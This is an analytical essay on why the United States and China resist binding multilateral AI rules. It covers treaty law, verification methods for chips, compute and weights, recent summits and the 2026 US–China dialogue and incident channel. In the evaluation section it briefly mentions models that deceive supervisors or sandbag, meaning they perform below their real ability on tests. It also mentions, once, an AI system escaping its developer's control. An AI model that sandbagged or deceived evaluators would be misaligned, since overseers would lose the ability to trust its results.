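# Why powerful states resist binding multilateral AI rules, and which verification regimes remain possible

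## What makes an international rule binding, and what does it take to verify one?

International AI governance covers the laws, agreements and institutions through which states try to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence across borders. The hardest part is governing frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop these systems using very large amounts of computing power. The systems can add to a country's wealth and military strength, but accidents or misuse could harm people anywhere, so governments, researchers and some developers have called for common rules. The United States and China have so far accepted no international rule that legally restricts their own frontier development and lets other states check whether they comply.

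A rule's legal force is separate from whether anyone can tell if a state obeys it. Some treaties fully bind their parties but are nearly impossible to check, and states monitor each other all the time without any treaty.

### Treaties and political commitments

A binding rule is a commitment that states accept as international law, normally in a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Under the principle of *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), a state must carry out a treaty in good faith even if its preferences change or its domestic law conflicts with the treaty. Most summit declarations are political commitments, which are public promises between governments that create no legal obligation.

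Whether an international agreement is a binding treaty depends on what the states intended. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on how to distinguish treaties from non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the conclusions that the commission's drafting committee had provisionally reached by June. A clause declaring the text non-binding normally settles the question, but it may not if other provisions contradict it. Without such a clause, a lawyer has to work out the states' common intention from all the evidence together, including how they behaved afterwards. The agreement's label is a poor guide. In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed a "memorandum of understanding" on their maritime boundary, which the International Court of Justice later held was a treaty.

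If a state breaks a treaty, the injured party can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing a trade concession. States can only protest and respond politically when another state breaks a political commitment. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) left open how much this difference changes what states do, but observed that governments word their agreements so carefully that they seem to think it matters. No world police force enforces either kind of agreement. Treaties also often allow withdrawal. Most arms control treaties repeat a clause from the 1963 nuclear test ban that lets a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests".

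### Obligation, precision and delegation

Because "binding" and "non-binding" are coarse categories, Abbott and colleagues rate agreements on three scales. Obligation is how legally binding the commitment is. It ranges from texts whose signatories expressly deny any legal intent, through promises to "endeavour" and duties with escape clauses, to unconditional duties. Precision is how exactly the text defines the conduct it requires or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". Delegation is how much authority the states give third parties, such as courts or international organisations, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. An agreement that is high on all three scales, or at least on obligation and delegation, is "hard" law, while weaker combinations are "soft" law.

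The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property rates high on all three measures because it is legally binding, it is detailed, and the organisation has its own procedure for ruling on disputes. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to anyone except the parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and deliberately not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues rate the American–Soviet arms control treaties as a group the same as the test ban, since the two superpowers accepted precise legal limits on their weapons but did not let outside judges rule on those limits.

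The effect of a vague rule depends on whether states have delegated its interpretation to a court. If they have, the court gains power because its rulings fill in the rule's meaning over the years, as happened in European competition law. Otherwise, each state interprets its own duty and stays free to decide case by case what it will do. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of every crime because it wanted to leave the court little room for interpretation.

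None of the scales measures how demanding a rule is. A declaration with no legal force can set the same limits as a treaty, and a treaty can set limits that its parties would have met anyway.

### Who joins, and what outlasts a single deal

A bilateral agreement has two parties, and a multilateral one has three or more. Multilateral agreements can be universal, meaning open to every state, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, or small-group ("minilateral"), meaning limited to a few chosen states. An agreement's size and hardness vary independently. The Group of 7, a club of rich democracies, rates low on all of Abbott and colleagues' scales, while the six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community gave a common authority real power over their heavy industry in the 1950s.

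A regime is more durable than a one-off bargain. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines it as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area. Principles are shared beliefs about how the world works and what is right, norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are ways of making collective decisions. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has all four. States share the belief that more nuclear-armed countries would mean more danger (a principle). States without the bomb forgo it and keep a right to civilian nuclear energy (norms). They must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material in peaceful use (a rule), and the agency's board decides how those checks develop (a procedure).

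In Krasner's account, a regime can survive changes to its rules, but it ends if states abandon its norms. He also excluded restraint based purely on short-term interest. In the Korean War, each side left certain enemy sanctuaries unbombed. Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, did not consider this a regime because the restraint could vanish as soon as interests or power shifted. Two countries that both happened to develop AI slowly for a year would not have a regime either.

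### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring gathers information on what a state does. Verification is the judgement, from that information, of whether the state complies. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, described this judgement as more political than technical. The information has gaps, the treaty's wording leaves doubtful cases, and in the end political leaders decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. (The AI literature is looser with the words: Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use "verification" for the whole process.)

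A state can use satellites, radars, sensors and other intelligence tools, together called national technical means, to monitor a rival without the rival's cooperation. It would run most of these even without a treaty. The 1963 test ban relied on them alone, and it left underground tests legal partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would need. Other methods need the rival's cooperation, including declarations, in which a state reports what it has and where, and on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors enter its territory to check that report. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles was the first to provide for extensive inspections on both countries' soil.

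*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that no single method is reliable, so negotiators combine them. Inspectors know from a state's declaration what they should find, short-notice visits test a sample of it, and satellites may detect sites that it omits. Omissions are the harder problem, because inspectors can confirm that a declaration is correct if they have access to the listed sites, but to confirm that it is complete they must find out whether anything is missing from it. The IAEA used to concentrate on material that states had declared, and the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991 exposed the weakness of that approach.

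States don't expect verification to catch every violation. In the 1970s the United States considered a treaty "adequately" verifiable if it was highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and cancel out the violator's advantage. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which also had to catch smaller breaches that did political harm, though Woolf found the two standards quite similar in practice. Under either standard, how much checking a state needs depends on how fast a hidden violation could hurt it.

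Whether a rule can be verified also depends on how it is drafted. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 legally limited the United States and Russia to at most 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each. But it had no agreed definition of which warheads counted, and the limit applied only on the last day of 2012. The two governments had plenty of data about each other's forces from an earlier treaty. Woolf explains that they still could not have verified compliance with the Moscow Treaty, because its text gave them nothing definite to compare the data with.

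### What there is to regulate in frontier AI

AI developers need data, algorithms and specialised processors, usually called chips. Only the chips are physical objects, and Harack and colleagues consider them the easiest of the three to place under verifiable controls. Governments can license their export, count them and try to trace them. Very few firms matter here, with Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China among the most important. The best gaming processors are nearly as capable as chips made for AI, so any threshold a rule sets will leave some useful hardware just outside it.

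**Data centres** house the chips and supply them with electricity and cooling. A large one is hard to hide from satellites, and a rival can estimate its size from the construction and the power supply. But nobody can see from outside which computations the machines are running. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to spread one training job over many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. A rule covering only the largest sites would then miss much of the training.

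**Training runs.** In training, a developer runs data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, over and over, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments it trains on, and then by six. A model with 500 billion values and 10 trillion fragments needs

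6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would do about three times that many in 87 days. Thresholds are precise, and developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross one. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse measure of what a model can do.

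A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can count missiles and watch engineers cut them up, but watching someone delete one copy of the weights doesn't show whether other copies exist. Rules on weights therefore tend to cover who may hold them, how securely, and whether the developer may publish them.

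**Evaluation results.** An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people supervising it. A rule could require developers to run certain tests, share the results, or hold back a model whose results cross a set threshold. The results are only as reliable as the tests. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep part of their test suites secret, since a developer who knows the questions can prepare the model for them. They also discuss sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Developers also worry that a foreign government's test software may do things unrelated to testing.

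### The powerful states and their preference for discretion

The United States and China matter most because their companies build the most capable models, so a rule on frontier development that left them out would restrain little of it. The European Union has fewer leading developers, but foreign companies must follow its law to sell in its large market. The United Kingdom has a major laboratory, Google DeepMind, and a government institute that tests frontier models. Russia trails in building frontier models, but it matters because it has a veto in the UN Security Council, a vast nuclear arsenal, and decades of experience negotiating verification with the United States.

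The prisoner's dilemma shows how rivals can gain from common rules. Suppose two rivals can each hold back from a dangerous system or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Krasner gave this as the classic case where regimes can help, because separate calculations of self-interest leave everyone worse off. Harack and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a state will more readily restrain itself if it can reliably see that its rival has done so too.

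The numbers depend on each side caring about its own score. If each cares only about its lead over the other, mutual restraint and a mutual race both produce a lead of zero, so neither gains from a deal. Krasner thought regimes were irrelevant to contests of this sort and pointed to how few existed in security. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their intense hostility, signed binding limits on their most important weapons and eventually let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. Mayhew and colleagues note that the last of these treaties has now expired without a replacement, and China was never a party to any of them. Rivalry therefore makes binding rules rare but not impossible, and it cannot by itself explain why the strongest states prefer to keep their discretion over AI when they might all gain from common rules.

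## What have the leading powers accepted and refused on AI?

The United States and China have both accepted international texts on AI. In November 2023 they were among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-organised statement on the risks of frontier AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. None of these texts is legally binding. Since 2025 the two governments have openly disagreed about whether international bodies should help govern AI.

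### The Council of Europe convention

The first treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The United States (then under President Biden), the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. A state that has signed must still ratify the treaty before it is committed to carrying it out, and the United States has not done so. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, before it binds any state.

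Parties to the convention must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm their rights. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and declares its choice.

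The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So a government could ratify the convention and let its companies train models of any size, or build military systems with them, without breaking it.

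Compliance checks are light. Each party reports on its own compliance to a conference of the parties and sets up a domestic oversight body, with no international inspector or court involved. The United States was willing to sign a legally binding text on these terms, but the terms barely limited its discretion over frontier AI development.

### Summit declarations and the United Nations

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

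The American administration refused to sign the Paris declaration because it objected to the content. Fear of being bound cannot explain the refusal, since the declaration had no legal force. A year later, at the next summit in New Delhi, the administration joined more than eighty other governments, including China, in endorsing a declaration built around voluntary initiatives. Fewer governments have agreed on military AI. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, also in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed principles for its responsible use, and neither the United States nor China did.

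The General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and others. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

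The panel published its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the panel gave evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. They work for an advocacy group that had proposed such a panel, and they see governments converging on AI governance based on human rights. That is hard to accept, because the country with the most capable models was one of the two that voted against the panel's membership. In any case, the panel can only advise, and cannot rule on a government's actions or require a laboratory to hand over data.

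### The American position

The Trump administration objects to international authority over AI as such. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A day earlier Trump had offered the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention. That offer is consistent with Kratsios's position because it would not subject American AI to international inspection.

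American officials gave their reasons more fully in June 2026 at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke of dispelling "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and in the organisation that China has proposed. Landau argued that American companies, not governments, had built the most advanced AI, and that no state-directed rival could keep pace with a free private sector. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented the summit's Declaration on AI Opportunity, which more than 20 countries support, and wanted governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction.

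The administration therefore does make international agreements about AI, with partners it has chosen and for purposes it has set. It has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of the technology. The administration controls China's access to advanced chips through export licences, which it can tighten or loosen on its own.

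Some Americans who share the administration's aims think it has chosen the wrong tactics. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that a country that stays out of the talks leaves its rival to write the standards, and that American companies will suffer in foreign markets as a result. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part and shape the rules.

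### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for two years. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Geneva meeting stalled, and recommend that future delegations combine senior officials with technical experts. Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

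The talks now run through the two countries' trade negotiators. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this was because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel, and they expected the dialogue to turn towards export controls as a result. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and hoped for a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiation. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that a first conversation had taken place during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the conversation, according to Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

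Xi was in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed. The American fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the phrase does not limit the talks to future superhuman systems. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items in nearly the same words, but it uses "AI" throughout and puts the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November.

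The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's official list did not use it. The word itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a small sign of how loosely the two governments committed to a common text.

More importantly, neither text defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a stolen model, a cyberattack by an AI agent, or a system that escapes its developer's control would count. Stan notes that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats, but the fact sheet did not include that test. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an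 alert. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement on that hotline was also short, but it had an annex that specified the circuits and teleprinters.

Without a definition, neither government could show that the other had broken its word by keeping quiet about an accident. The channel works only when the side with the information wants to share it, but it could still be useful, because a government that fears blame for a runaway system has its own reasons to call. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought that working groups of this kind could keep problems from escalating. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

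Within days, Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What happened in November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi would both attend a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, but he did not propose that either country test the other's models.

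Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more contact and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. Euronews contrasted the two leaders in its headline that day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

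By early December neither government appeared to have announced holding the promised November round of the AI dialogue. They may have held it quietly, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as that round. The September texts did not set an agenda or require a public report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides kept even this simple promise.

Bessent reported the firmest new pledge in a CNBC interview the day after the meeting, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to the launch of a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles, while the last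 might cover little beyond the decision to go to war. "Involved" is also vague, since it would include a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

Biden and Xi had already made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was also political and nobody could check it, but it applied to one specific decision.

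Bessent thought the military pledge would survive the competition over AI, which continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

For 13 years, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any large military power can block a result. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to produce a text, and that the governments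 left open whether it will be legally binding.

The United States had proposed a slower process, with five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both risked little by allowing the decision, because each can still refuse the resulting text. But governments have now agreed to write rules on a military use of AI, and drafting them would force governments to argue over definitions they have so far avoided.

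### Grading the record

The table grades these texts on Abbott and colleagues' three scales and adds a column for verification. The grades are judgements based on the texts and on what governments have disclosed about them.

| Text | United States | China | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed, not ratified | Outside | High for states that ratify, with wide exemptions | Low to moderate | Low: conference of the parties | Self-reporting and domestic oversight |
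| Paris declaration (February 2025) | Refused | Signed | None | Low | None | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Voted against the panel's members | Supports | None | Low | Low: the panel can only advise | None |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Outside | Author | None | Low | None | None |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity (June 2026) | Author | Outside | None | Low | None | None |
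| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Agreed | Agreed | None: political commitment | Low: "incident" undefined | None | None |
| Human control of military decisions (November 2026) | Announced by Bessent | Xi endorsed human control in general terms | None: political commitment | Low | None | None |
| Autonomous weapons mandate (November 2026) | Did not block; wants a non-binding text | Did not block | Undecided for the future rules | Still to be drafted | Undecided | Undecided |

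Only the convention scores high on obligation, and it exempts the activities that the two powers most want to protect. The texts that impose no legal duties on them are vague too, so the need to get states to accept a legal duty does not fully explain the vagueness.

### Does China favour binding rules?

China's record at the UN gives the impression that it wants firm international law on AI and that the United States is blocking it. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for an international AI governance institution within the UN framework. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, supports the UN's role, common standards, risk testing, and sharing information about threats. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

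These are proposals for cooperation that set no legal limit on what anyone may build. The Action Plan asks countries to develop testing and exchange information, but it doesn't let foreigners examine a Chinese laboratory or data centre. Li said the new organisation would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries gain access to AI, and coordinate governance. It could gain authority over its members later, but China has not asked for a body that could inspect them.

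Autonomous weapons are a better test because China has endorsed a legal ban on some of them. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that it did not mean their development. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, so banning it would leave nearly everything that militaries are developing legal. In 2023 China abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported and Russia opposed.

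The Chinese government explains its approach in terms of development and sovereignty. In the 2023 initiative, it insisted that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that suppliers must respect the laws of the countries they sell to. It objected to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back, a clear reference to American export controls. On this view, the UN is the proper forum because every state has a voice there, while a club of rich democracies could set the rules before China and developing countries joined the negotiations.

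Wong and Fedasiuk interpret China's motives less generously. They think that China gains prestige in developing countries by offering AI as a public good, and that its standards help Chinese companies export their models and make it harder for American companies to compete. They add that its engagement may be more performance than substance. Asia Times reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which Chinese commentators treated as a sign that it was gaining an advantage. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can sincerely resent export controls and also enjoy the diplomatic credit for opposing them.

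China also does not object to regulating AI as such. Wong and Fedasiuk describe domestic rules that require developers to register and undergo review before offering a model to the public, and that control training data and model outputs. The Chinese state is thus willing to bind its own companies, but in its international proposals it keeps for itself the decision on whether they comply. It does accept foreign inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit Chinese sites, but it has offered nothing comparable for frontier AI.

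No government has yet proposed a verified limit on frontier development to both the United States and China, so it is unknown how China would respond to a serious offer. The United States has refused global governance so plainly that China can support it with little risk of being bound by it. On the present record, China wants the UN to have a larger role than the United States does, and it would accept a legal ban on a few weapons that it probably doesn't want. Neither position would require China to give up discretion over its most capable systems.

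## What does a powerful state lose by being bound?

A state that accepts a binding rule gives up options it might want later in return for some influence over what other states do. Scholars of international relations disagree about how good this trade is for powerful states. Some think powerful governments underestimate how much rules can benefit them. Others think powerful states lose more than weak ones by accepting rules, because a rival may gain more from the deal or because a powerful state can get most of what it wants without one.

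### Why self-interested states want rules at all

Robert Keohane made the best-known case for regimes in *After Hegemony* (1984). He started from the assumptions of realism, which sees states as self-interested and stresses that no higher authority exists to enforce their promises, but concluded that realists were too pessimistic about cooperation. Fearon (1998) sets out Keohane's reasons in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Regimes gather information about what states do, which makes cheating easier to spot and a good reputation more valuable. Their written rules define what counts as cheating. They also link issues, so a government can trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another, and has more to lose if relations break down.

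The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why information matters so much. Suppose the two rivals play it every year for the same points (3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for the racer and 1 for the other if only one races), and each values next year's points at a fraction δ of this year's. Each holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth 4 in the first year and 2 in every year after that. Holding back is therefore worth at least as much as cheating if δ is at least 1/2.

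If the victim needs n years to find out and respond, the cheater collects 4 points in each of those years, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/2. Verification regimes make this condition easier to meet by reducing n. A government with δ = 0.9 would keep the deal if its rival could detect cheating and respond within six years, while one with δ = 0.6 would keep it only if the rival could do so within one year.

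In Keohane's theory, a powerful state loses little by being bound, because it mainly gives up the freedom to cheat and gains when its rivals give that up too. It would be strong evidence against the theory if states often passed up clear joint gains even when they dealt with each other constantly and could monitor each other well.

### The fear that a rival gains more

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that Keohane and his allies had misunderstood realism. Realists worry about cheating, but they also worry about relative gains, because a partner that grows stronger today may become a threat tomorrow. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

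U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. Between close allies k is small, and between enemies it is large.

Suppose a deal gives one state 3.5 points a year and the other 2.5, when racing would give each of them 2. The second state gains half a point but falls a full point behind, so the deal is worth 2.5 − k to it, where k is the weight it puts on each point of the gap. If k is above 0.5, it refuses. An even split of 3 points each removes this objection, but each state can still gain in the short run by cheating. With k = 1, racing while the other complies is worth 7 points, compared with 4 when k = 0, because the cheater also values its lead. To keep the deal, both states then need a δ, the weight they put on next year's payoff relative to this year's, of at least 0.8 instead of 0.5.

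John Mearsheimer went further in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, published in the mid-1990s. He argued that great powers create institutions to keep or increase their share of world power, and that these institutions have almost no independent effect. If he is right, a strong state would sign only rules that suit it and would drop them when the balance of power changed.

Fearon thought Grieco and others in this school had not explained why rivals couldn't divide the benefits of a deal so that the balance of power stayed the same. Relative gains block a deal only if such a division is impossible and neither state can credibly promise not to exploit its extra strength later. Fearon also found the school's evidence thin. American and European trade negotiators had bargained hard, but there was little sign that either side feared the other would turn its gains into military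 threats or extortion. This is a fair criticism of the trade cases, but one would least expect such fears in trade between allies, so the criticism applies less to military technology.

Other critics tried to work out when relative gains matter. Duncan Snidal's model suggested that they matter most between two states and less as more states join, while Robert Powell's tied their importance to whether a state could use force without losing too much. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco thought Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's approach constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states mind falling behind.

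### Why states leave agreements soft

Governments often spend months negotiating an important agreement and then declare it unenforceable, which large companies rarely do. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, treat this as a puzzle, because a promise that is easier to break is usually worth less.

For Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, much of the answer is sovereignty costs, the freedom of action or authority a state loses by accepting a rule. The loss is modest if the state only gives up some choices on one issue. It is greater if an outside body can make decisions the state did not foresee, and greatest where the rule affects national security or the relationship between a government and its citizens. Uncertainty also favours soft law, because a government that doesn't know how a problem will develop can sign a vague or non-binding agreement, see how it works, and tighten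 it later.

Guzman and Meyer add a third reason, loss avoidance. When a company breaks a contract, it pays damages, so the other company gains what it loses. States almost never pay each other damages. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) explains that a state that breaks its word loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and no other state gains what it loses. A harder agreement therefore deters more violations, but each one that still occurs causes a larger net loss.

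Suppose a violation destroys 10 points of value for the two states, and the reaction to it destroys another 5 under a soft agreement or 15 under a treaty. If states would break the soft agreement 20 per cent of the time and the treaty 15 per cent, the expected losses are 3 and 3.75 points, so the soft agreement is better. If they would break the treaty only 5 per cent of the time, its expected loss would be 1.25 points, and the states should sign it.

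Guzman and Meyer's "delegation theory" is more directly about power. Delegation here means letting one state, or a few, change the rules, rather than giving authority to a court. States that suspect a rule will become wrong may want someone to be able to revise it without a full renegotiation. Under soft law, a state can depart from the rule with fairly mild consequences and hope that others follow. Others are more likely to follow a powerful state than a weak one, so powerful states have more reason to favor this arrangement.

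Courts threaten that control. Guzman and Meyer point out that an international tribunal's ruling normally binds only the parties to the case but also changes what every other member expects the rule to mean. The United States helped create the World Trade Organization's appeals body in the 1990s, later complained that it was inventing obligations, and then blocked new appointments. By the end of 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals.

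Sovereignty costs and loss avoidance explain the form of an agreement better than they explain why there is no agreement, because both explanations rest on the assumption that the states want some deal. They also don't explain why the non-binding AI texts are vague.

### High compliance and shallow treaties

States obey most of the treaties they sign. Abram and Antonia Chayes and other members of the "managerial school" took this as evidence that punishment matters little. They attributed most violations to unclear texts, a lack of administrative capacity or unexpected changes, and recommended consultation and technical help. If they are right, a powerful state could accept demanding rules without much risk that others would exploit its compliance.

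Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that the evidence on compliance is biased by how governments choose treaties. They compared relying on it to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may make no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise avoid treaties they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed looking at a treaty's depth, which is how far it changes what states would otherwise have done.

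Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishment. With the model's numbers, even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of much more than 37 per cent.

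Downs and colleagues found that many arms agreements were shallow, meaning they required little change from the states that signed them. SALT II, the American–Soviet missile treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. But in the 1990s governments made deeper cuts to trade barriers, and also stopped the losing side in a trade dispute from vetoing the ruling.

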